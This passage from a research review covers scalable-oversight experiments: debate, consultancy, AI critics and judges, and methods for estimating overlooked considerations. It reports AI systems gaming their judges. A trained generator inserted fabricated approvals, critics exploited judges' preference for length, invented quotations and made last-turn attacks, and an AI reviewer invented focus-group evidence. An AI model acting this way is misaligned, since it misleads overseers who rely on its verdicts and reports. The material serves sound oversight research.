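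The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which the participant ended up right even though the AI's first answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI simply switched to the right answer. In 40, the participant caught the AI in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies. This is some evidence that questioning can work, but participants would catch fewer contradictions in a more consistent AI.

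The second experiment gave people much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to investigate when checking its answer. The list didn't help. Freelancers who received it reached 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

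After doing their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the AI's claims may have made people trust its conclusion. In the hospital example, an overseer could similarly confirm the travel times and feel surer about the site, though she has learned nothing about the basement.

Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen an AI answer. The group is too small to prove much, but their scores give an overseer some reason to investigate a few cases herself before she reads the AI's recommendation.

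At the time, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. The debate experiments described below don't provide one, because they assign the consultant an answer to defend instead of letting it choose.

### Judges who already have a view of the subject

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which judges already have opinions, unlike a hidden science fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true. One claim, that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, is true, but somebody who believes in masks might reject it. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with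 access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions in both protocols. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, but only the first difference was statistically significant.

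The consultancy figures show how much depended on which answer the consultant had to defend:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Judges who ended up right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing unopposed for a false answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right answer to abandon it. In 2023, GPT-4 had rarely misled judges, though with different material.

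In the most recent of these experiments, Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 and questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Judges who read debates became more accurate, as described earlier, while accuracy under consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start below chance and so had more room to improve, which makes the final scores, 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy, a fairer comparison than the changes in accuracy.

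Debate's advantage over assigned consultancy has thus held with newer models and with judges who have opinions of their own. But 57.6% is far below the 84% and 88% in the hidden-story experiments, and an overseer could hardly rely on it. Pooling the verdicts of several judges helped somewhat. With a weighted vote among people who had judged the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

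Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the judges' instructions. Reading a debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%.

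## Critics and debate with weaker AI judges on code, logic and mathematics

In the hidden-story experiments, an AI could help the judge by quoting the right passage. A judge who can already see the whole problem and answer needs a different kind of help, because she may have every line of a faulty program in front of her and not notice the fault until a critic names an input that makes the program fail. The overseer of the hospital decision would be in this position if she had both the basement drawing and the flood survey but had not connected them.

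Early results with weaker AI judges were mixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that these judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on all nine of their tasks. But on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering by itself.

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*, Elasky and Nakasako (2026) reported that judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons. Debate did worst on programming tasks where two AIs had each written a faulty program. Judges recognised that both were wrong 11% of the time after a debate, against 62% after hearing each AI separately. Elasky and Nakasako suspected that a judge who sees two AIs answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. In *Debate Helps Weak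 Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they and Naman Goyal later attributed the problem to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the programming benchmark, which marked some sound programs as wrong.

### A critic that may agree

The later paper runs debates on 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

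1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. The same model, now in the role of critic, examines the solution and states whether it agrees.
3. The proposer and critic exchange further speeches.
4. A weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

The researchers compared this protocol with open consultancy, where the proposer faces no critic. Neither protocol forces an AI to defend an answer it considers wrong.

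They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can look accurate when most solutions are right. For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's acceptances that were justified, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

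A second F1 does the same for incorrect solutions and the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts every solution. Its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378, because its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

The first paper tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added three pairings on mathematics. The table shows the judges' macro-F1 for each kind of material they saw.

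| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
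| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on both logic pairings and the first code pairing. The gain on that code pairing shrank to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. They found no gain on the other two code pairings.

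A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit of a full debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with one critique as with a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. More text from the proposer's side did not give the same benefit. When the researchers added a second consultant with its own solution, one judge showed no significant improvement and another got worse.

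On mathematics, debate scored higher than consultancy on all three pairings. Much of this lead arose because consultancy hurt the judges, who did worse after reading a one-sided defence of the solution than after reading the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, one critique clearly helped only the Qwen3.5-35B judge. An overseer who would otherwise just read the AI's recommendation should therefore expect a smaller benefit than the comparison with consultancy suggests.

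Julian Michael, who led the hidden-story study with human debaters, objected in a comment that letting the critic agree makes the setup closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. He also worried that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues conceded that their debates were not adversarial. They answered the concern about macro-F1 by noting that debate had also raised plain accuracy by about 8 to 11 points on the three pairings it helped in the first paper.

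### What the judge takes from the critic

Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two code pairings where debate didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

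The judge also had to check the critic's claim instead of repeating it. When a verdict was right, the researchers examined the judge's written reasoning to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges that benefited from debate did so at least 78% of the time under every protocol. The gpt-oss judge did so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony.

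Other results cast doubt on how much even the better judges relied on their own checking. On the pairings that benefited, the judges' macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. Elasky and colleagues later reported that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop probably occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder, but Elasky and colleagues still concluded that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

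If so, a judge with a critic is about as reliable as the critic. The researchers also tried a stronger judge on the Qwen3.5-122B debates, the same 122B model that had served as critic. Macro-F1 stayed at about 0.84 with debate but rose from 0.692 to 0.805 with consultancy, so debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3. In the hospital case, this kind of judge would reject the riverside site if the critic pointed out the generators, and would probably accept it if the critic missed them.

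Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. On the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. This is valuable in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the reasoning behind it.

### Training an AI against a weaker judge

None of these models had been trained to get favourable verdicts from the judge, and such training can make a judge much less reliable. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on simple mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

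In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics.

1. The model acts as the generator and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, with different instructions, acts as the critic and writes a critique.
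3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward is $r$, the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$. If six votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The judge stays frozen, meaning that it never changes.

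In the baseline, the judge saw the generator's solution without a critique. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model using rewards based on the true answers, which an overseer would not normally have.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy held steady for much longer after the peak. This stability matters more than the 45% gain, because an overseer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and needs a method that still works if she trains for too long.

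The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Suppose the judge accepts $w$ correct answers and $x$ wrong ones, and rejects $y$ correct answers and $z$ wrong ones. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{wz - xy}{\sqrt{(w+x)(y+z)(w+y)(x+z)}}$$

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.58. If the generator becomes more persuasive and the judge then accepts 74 of the right answers and 22 of the wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.24. Its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, so the problem is easier to see in the MCC. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

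The baseline generator learned to add made-up comments to its solutions in which the critic and the judge approved its work. It did this in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

In one example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. In how many different orders might the remaining letters be typed? The generator reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, and that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and go first, which gives $2^7 = 128$ orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive after she has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 allows $k + 2$ possibilities, and the total is

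$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

The judge repeated the generator's argument and accepted 128. The mistake was an omission, and the question contained everything the judge needed to find it.

### Why the critic had to be brief

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic also fooled the judge. Its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post on the experiment that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The team then penalised critiques above a word limit, and found that limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all worked. The critic's private reasoning still had no length limit.

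Even within the limit, the critic did not become honest. In some runs it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this, because only the generator's first answer matters once training is over. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts.

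In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw a critic dominate the debate more completely. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, or somewhat over 500 words. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

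The proposer's accuracy rose anyway, and with the weaker of two judges it rose more than in training without a critic. This could happen because training compared several attempts at the same problem, so the proposer could learn from small differences in how often its answers were rejected. The results come from a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. Still, the results show that training can improve the answers while the verdicts get worse. An overseer might accept that if they only want a better-trained AI, but not if they use the verdict to approve a hospital.

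Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or making both sides give their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would make the protocol reliable or just lead to subtler tricks. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found a similar problem with a format called a prover–estimator game, where the trained AIs settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator.

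### Many considerations in 150 words

A word limit does little harm when one mistake decides the answer. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to find the "single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues. In one debate, the AI answering the question gave a minimum that no permitted numbers could reach, and the critic explained the problem in four sentences. Pointing out that the generators are below the flood level would take even fewer.

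Many modest drawbacks are harder to fit in. A critic with 150 words could mention five at 30 words each, with little room for evidence. In the feature-debate example, ten small arguments against the riverside site together outweighed everything the judge had heard. The critic could not present all ten, and if its reward depends on the verdict, it will probably spend its words on whichever point seems most likely to sway the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may keep out substantive criticism and let subtle flaws through.

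Training may partly make up for this, because the limit applies to each critique but not to the generator's solution. If critiques about flooding lose the generator votes in some cases and critiques about ambulance access do so in others, it could learn to cover both before a critic raises either one. But it would only learn to cover considerations that some critic had raised and the judge had taken seriously. An overseer could also ask several critics for one short point each. None of these experiments tested that, and a judge that prefers long texts might side with the critics again.

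Critics also do not reliably convey their knowledge to the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too resistant to changing its verdict.

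They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. The critic then began inventing quotations from the generator's solution. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and the answers more accurate, though replies had not helped with the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not hold when the judge can barely follow the problem or when training has made the critic dishonest.

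### Does the critic need training too?

Training two opponents is slow and difficult, so it would be convenient if an ordinary critic were enough. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), from the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* without training anything. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They imitated training by favouring the solutions that scored best and the critiques that did most damage. With enough samples, the chosen solution approaches the one that best survives its strongest critique:

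$$\max_{a}\,\min_{c}\; J(a, c)$$

Here $J(a,c)$ is the judge's estimate that solution $a$ is correct after it reads critique $c$.

On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection of solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered the solutions' accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

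Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs. Critics that did not train alongside the generator did no better than no critic, and sometimes did worse. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among a few dozen samples puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, during which the generator can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Gould and colleagues say they may have applied too little pressure to see a benefit, and their main tests used only 28 questions. For now, an ordinary critic looks adequate for checking a single answer, but an overseer should be wary of training an AI against a critic that never changes.

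### Experts who can change their minds

The critics in these training experiments gained nothing by agreeing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, instead asked two AI consultants to work out together which of them was right. The consultants began with different answers to a difficult multiple-choice question. In each of up to five rounds, they identified the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and then each kept its answer or adopted the other's. Afterwards, a weaker model gave the verdict.

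| Protocol | Judge's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The method beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. In a comparison of judges of different strengths, it scored 6.3 points higher than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points lower with the two stronger judges.

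The weakest judges may have gained most because they had little left to decide. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in the reported cases the judge adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants agreed on the right answer. The stronger consultant in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average before discussion, so an overseer who knew which one to trust could have done slightly better by accepting its first answer.

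Sometimes both consultants settled on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They also assume that the consultants are honest. If two AIs recommend the riverside site from the start, they have no disagreement to examine. If they disagree, searching for the crux might reveal something neither had mentioned, such as one AI's assumption that the generators would be on an upper floor.

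### Questions without an answer key

The researchers could tell when a judge had been fooled because all these tasks have an answer they could check. Elasky and colleagues recommend that overseers test whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before using debate. Neither they nor Kenton and colleagues tested whether their results apply to open-ended work. Kenton and colleagues expect that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer.

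Accuracy on these tasks also does not measure coverage. A critic can prove a program incorrect by showing that it fails on one valid input, whatever the program's other strengths. But a hospital site can have a serious drawback and still be the best one available, so the judge has to weigh the drawback as well as recognise it.

A correct answer can also rest on incomplete reasoning. In a pilot test of mathematics problems for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one proposer reached the right number by assuming that a sequence was the best possible. The critic accepted that assumption without checking it, although the whole argument depended on it. A score based on the final answer counts this as a success. Similarly, an AI might recommend the best hospital site without considering flooding, and then ignore flooding again when choosing among sites where it matters.

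These studies come closest to evidence about missing considerations in a by-product of one of them. Elasky and his co-authors ran debates on BigCodeBench, the programming benchmark used for the earlier negative results, and asked other models to look for faults in the benchmark using the transcripts, instructions and tests. Those models flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task's instructions asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, and both debaters' programs produced ten, but the official test expected nine.

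The benchmark's creators had apparently not noticed the conflict, so the debates could help reveal a problem missing from the answer key. The researchers could then confirm it by comparing the instructions with the test. For open-ended tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of the true answer. Such a judge might catch more omissions than the weaker one, but it could not count the considerations that it also missed.

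## Asking reviewers what is missing and estimating what remains

An overseer without an answer key can still ask a reviewer what an answer leaves out. If she asks several reviewers and compares their lists, she can also estimate how many considerations none of them found. Both approaches suit open-ended work such as the hospital decision, but AI reviewers notice omissions much less reliably than they notice mistakes.

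### Critics that find more and invent more

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for faults in answers, either unaided or with critiques written by a language model. Those with the critiques found more faults at every level of severity, though most of the extra faults they found were minor. The biggest increase was in coverage critiques, which point out something the answer leaves out, while accuracy critiques increased only modestly. The model had learned from critiques by the same pool of people, so its critiques probably reminded them of points they could have made themselves.

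Two years later OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a critic for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred its critiques of real errors to human ones in 63% of cases, and that it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But it invented some bugs. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

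AI critics of scientific papers show the same trade-off. In *PRISM* (2026), a system called Reviewer2 found 64% of a pooled list of critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%. At least 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. A pooled list cannot include a flaw that every reviewer missed, so Reviewer2 probably found less than 64% of all the flaws in the papers.

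A debate critic may need only one decisive error, but a reviewer looking for gaps has to keep searching after finding the first. Models tend to stop early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), researchers planted security vulnerabilities in code files. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of them in C files with one vulnerability each, but only 39% in files with nine. Almost everything it reported was real, so avoiding false alarms may be part of why it missed so many. An AI reviewing the hospital proposal might similarly mention parking, noise and staffing, and then stop. The overseer can then list those points and ask what else is missing.

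Missed gaps can matter more than badly repaired ones. *FilingLoop* (2026) tested AI agents that review and revise corporate filings, and compared their work with a reference list of requirements. In the better version of the system, the reviewing agents had never raised 87.6% of the requirements that remained unmet. They had raised the other 12.4%, but the revisions did not satisfy those requirements.

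### Why a gap is hard to see

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could spot missing text under very easy conditions. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences, and lists of changes to computer code, then gave a model both versions and asked it to name the missing lines.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. No model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested found almost all the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code.

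Models did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because a higher deletion rate creates more runs of consecutive missing lines. A model can copy out a run from the original until it reaches a line that survived, but it has to stop after every line when single deletions are scattered through the text.

They also tried putting the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without extended reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives some pieces of the text more weight than others. Fu and colleagues suggest that the placeholder helps because it gives attention some text to act on, which a deletion does not.

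An overseer has neither advantage, because she has no complete version of the hospital recommendation to compare with the AI's and cannot put a placeholder where she does not know there is a gap. A simple program could get a perfect score on AbsenceBench by comparing the two texts line by line, but no such program could find the generators. Fu and colleagues accept that a model could solve their benchmark and still be poor at noticing omissions elsewhere.

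Newer models may well score higher. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a similarly mechanical task, naming every word in a list of 15 that satisfied a rule, such as containing a double letter. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.1 was much worse at naming the whole set than at judging one word at a time. Reasoning almost eliminated the difference, but it did not help GPT-5.1 write a complete set of tests for a computer program, a task with no simple rule to apply. The considerations that bear on a hospital site do not follow from a simple rule either.

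Chen and colleagues also asked models to review lists containing planted errors. The models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an included item by looking at it alone, but can notice a missing item only by thinking of it, which the list's author failed to do.

The same weakness appears when AI judges review medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied the kind of notes AI systems write from recorded consultations. They made pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and checked whether an AI judge with the transcript scored the flawed one lower. A judge guessing at random would do so half the time. Across eight judge setups, the judge scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it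 was an omission. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may not share this weakness.

Rewording the instructions and letting judges vote did not make the judges useful for finding omissions. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes.

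The overseer could use the same method on the hospital's documents. An AI would list the facts in the building plans and the flood survey, then check whether the recommendation deals with each one. If the plans include the basement drawing, the AI has a specific question to answer instead of "Is anything missing?" But the list would contain thousands of harmless facts, and models disagree about which ones are important. When two models graded how serious it would be to omit clinical details, their agreement was barely better than chance until Fox and colleagues supplied a written rubric. The method also cannot find a consideration that appears in none of the documents.

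### Reviews of real work

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, asked AI models to find overlooked considerations in six areas of its research (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025).

1. An AI compiled a 15–20 page overview of the academic literature. Staff added GiveWell's published report on the subject and some internal material.
2. A model produced 20 to 30 possible critiques, checked whether the report already covered each one, estimated how much it would matter, and selected the top 15.
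3. GiveWell's researchers decided which were worth investigating.

| Research area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis in pregnancy | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

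GiveWell estimates that about 15% of the critiques were useful. Its informal impression was that this share had risen to around 30% by December 2025, mainly because the models produced fewer fabrications and interpreted its research more accurately. Of the 17 points worth investigating, six were new. One was that floods and heavy rain make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine, and that none of the trials measuring deaths had taken place in a severe flood year. Another was that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is at its lowest, so some would have gained weight anyway. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the treatment's effect.

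The AI also made up evidence for reasonable concerns. It suggested that chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems, and supported this with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. A reviewer who rejected every critique that cited false evidence would have thrown out a point that GiveWell plans to investigate.

GiveWell's own researchers decided which critiques were useful. They knew the work best, but they were judging criticism of their own work and may have been too quick to dismiss some points. They also couldn't tell what the AI had missed. The seasonal malaria project offered a partial check, because a human team was spending several weeks looking for weaknesses in the same programme. The AI independently raised some of the same concerns. This is encouraging, though GiveWell publishes so much of its thinking that the model's training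 data might have included some of them.

The AI was most helpful in areas that GiveWell had studied least. It rarely raised anything new about bed nets, one of the most thoroughly researched areas. GiveWell does not expect these reviews to change its grants much, but thinks they can be worth the 75 minutes of staff time each takes. At that rate, the overseer with two hundred proposals would need 250 hours. On its blog, GiveWell reports that an AI tool can catch errors in its cost-effectiveness models, but that using AI to critique its research has had "more limited success".

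Outside reviewers can also look for gaps that an author has a reason to leave. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several reports in which the AI developer Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted version and assessed the redactions as well as the argument. It thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would benefit from further analysis in places.

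That review covered a version dated February 11. METR also reviewed a revised version that Anthropic sent on March 3. METR (2026) later published an original and an updated review of a section on the risks of AI automating research. Repeated rounds let a reviewer check whether the author has filled a gap. But METR relied on Anthropic for the unredacted report and other materials. A reviewer in this position can notice that an argument lacks necessary evidence, but will find it harder to notice a fact that none of the materials mention.

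### Estimating how many nobody found

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain in a document after an inspection, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) surveys the early work.

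Suppose that two reviewers look for considerations missing from the hospital recommendation. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found half of the first reviewer's 12. If the second reviewer also found half of everything there was to find, the total is 20. Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general formula, in which $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of items on both:

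$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the reviewers found $12 + 10 - 6 = 16$ considerations, so about four remain. The overseer does not learn what they are, but she has a reason to request another review.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent, so knowing that the first reviewer found a particular consideration should not change the chance that the second did too. The basic formula also assumes that each reviewer is as likely to find one consideration as any other.

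Researchers have used related models to estimate how many relevant articles a literature review has missed. The estimate can depend heavily on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a medical review for which one model gave an estimate of 82 missing articles (95% confidence interval 52 to 128) and another gave 127 (86 to 186).

With more than two reviewers, the overseer can look at how many points only one of them raised. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, did this for 298 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. Two separate committees had reviewed each paper, usually with seven or eight reviewers in all. A language model split the reviews into individual claims and grouped the ones that raised the same issue. If $m$ reviewers raise $S$ different issues, of which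 $f_1$ come from exactly one reviewer and $f_2$ from exactly two, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = S + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

Suppose eight reviewers raise 27 different issues. If 22 were each raised by only one reviewer and three by two, the estimated total is about 78. If only five were each raised by one reviewer and 15 by two, the estimated total is about 28, and the review is nearly finished.

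In the real data, reviewers raised an average of 27 issues per paper, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. The estimated total for a typical paper was about 90, so one reviewer finds about 6% of the issues and all of a paper's reviewers together find about 31%. Some of these issues are mistaken. The final versions of the papers contradicted 18.2% of the concrete claims, though some authors may have added the missing material after the review.

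Liu and colleagues make clear that their estimate of 90 covers only the issues that would eventually come up if they kept drawing reviewers from the same pool, so it leaves out any issue that nobody in that pool would raise.

### When reviewers miss the same things

Suppose that the two hospital reviewers again find 12 and 10 considerations, but that nine are on both lists. The estimated total is then

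$$\frac{12 \times 10}{9} \approx 13.3$$

Together they have found 13, so the review may be finished, but the overseer would see the same result if both reviewers were AIs that raised the obvious points and never considered where the generators are.

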